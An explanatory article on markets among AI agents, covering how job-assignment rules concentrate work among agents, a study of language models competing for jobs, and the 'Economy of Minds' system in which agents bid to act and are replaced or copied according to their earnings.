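An AI agent can run as many copies of itself as its owner will pay for, so it can do many more jobs at once than a person can. In AI-Work, the best-rated agent can therefore win every job for which it is competitive, up to a limit the platform sets. A higher limit concentrates work among fewer agents, especially if the jobs are alike.

Chiu and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent has an equal share and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. The coefficient fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types. Agents have a separate reputation for each type of job, so adding types gave more agents a chance to lead in one. The 100 agents acted at random, which shows that the rules for assigning jobs can produce concentration even when agents have no strategy.

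The conference summary of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes a few agents capturing most of the work, with far more inequality than among human workers. This did not happen in the main test of language models, where an agent could take at most three jobs per round. Eight language models and two simple programs took part, so an equal share would have been 10% of the market. Among the language models, GPT-OSS-120B won the most, 15%, by bidding low, and Llama 4 Maverick won the least, 3.7%.

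The credence-goods markets also became concentrated, but here it was because the AI buyers favored low prices. Each seller that attracted any buyers usually served about three of the four, compared with one or two in the experiment with people. A buyer with only one serious seller has a poor outside option and is therefore less free to refuse a contract.

### A market that serves one shared task

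A designer can also use a market to organise agents that all work on the same task. Qi, Su and colleagues built such a system in *Economy of Minds* (2026), using agents with limited abilities, such as a planner, an executor and a verifier for mathematics problems. These groups contained 10 to 17 agents, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026).

At each step, every agent checks whether its instructions apply to the current situation. The highest bidder among those whose instructions apply acts next and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent pays the system, and any agent whose action earns a reward keeps the reward.

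Suppose the planner bids 2, the executor 3 and the verifier 4, and the verifier's action earns a reward of 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 3, the executor pays 3 and receives 4, and the verifier pays 4 and receives 10. The planner and the executor each gain 1 and the verifier gains 6. Agents that act early can therefore earn something from a later success. If the group fails, the verifier loses 4, while the other two still gain 1 each.

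Over many tasks, the system removes agents that run out of money and replaces them with corrected versions. It also makes modified copies of the richest agents. The underlying language model stays the same, so only the agents' instructions change.

On a set of mathematics problems, a group of agents running on Llama 3.1 8B improved from 15.9% correct to 57.0% in its best run, while a single agent with the same model scored 51.9%. But the group averaged 43.9% across runs, which is lower than the single agent's score. On financial research, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent.

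The auction contributed relatively little to the financial result. Accuracy fell to 48.0% without the auction, to 33.5% when the system stopped copying successful agents, and to 26.0% when it stopped introducing corrected versions of failed ones. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from selecting and rewriting agents. Qi told John that the team plans to compare larger groups with single models that have the same computing budget.

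The payments in this system resemble those between a worker and a subcontractor, but the agents don't negotiate them. When a new agent first qualifies to act, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, which guarantees the agent one trial, and never changes the bid after that. An agent also can't keep its instructions or refuse to hand over control if the system replaces it. The payments serve to identify which agents help with the designers' task, and they stop when training ends.
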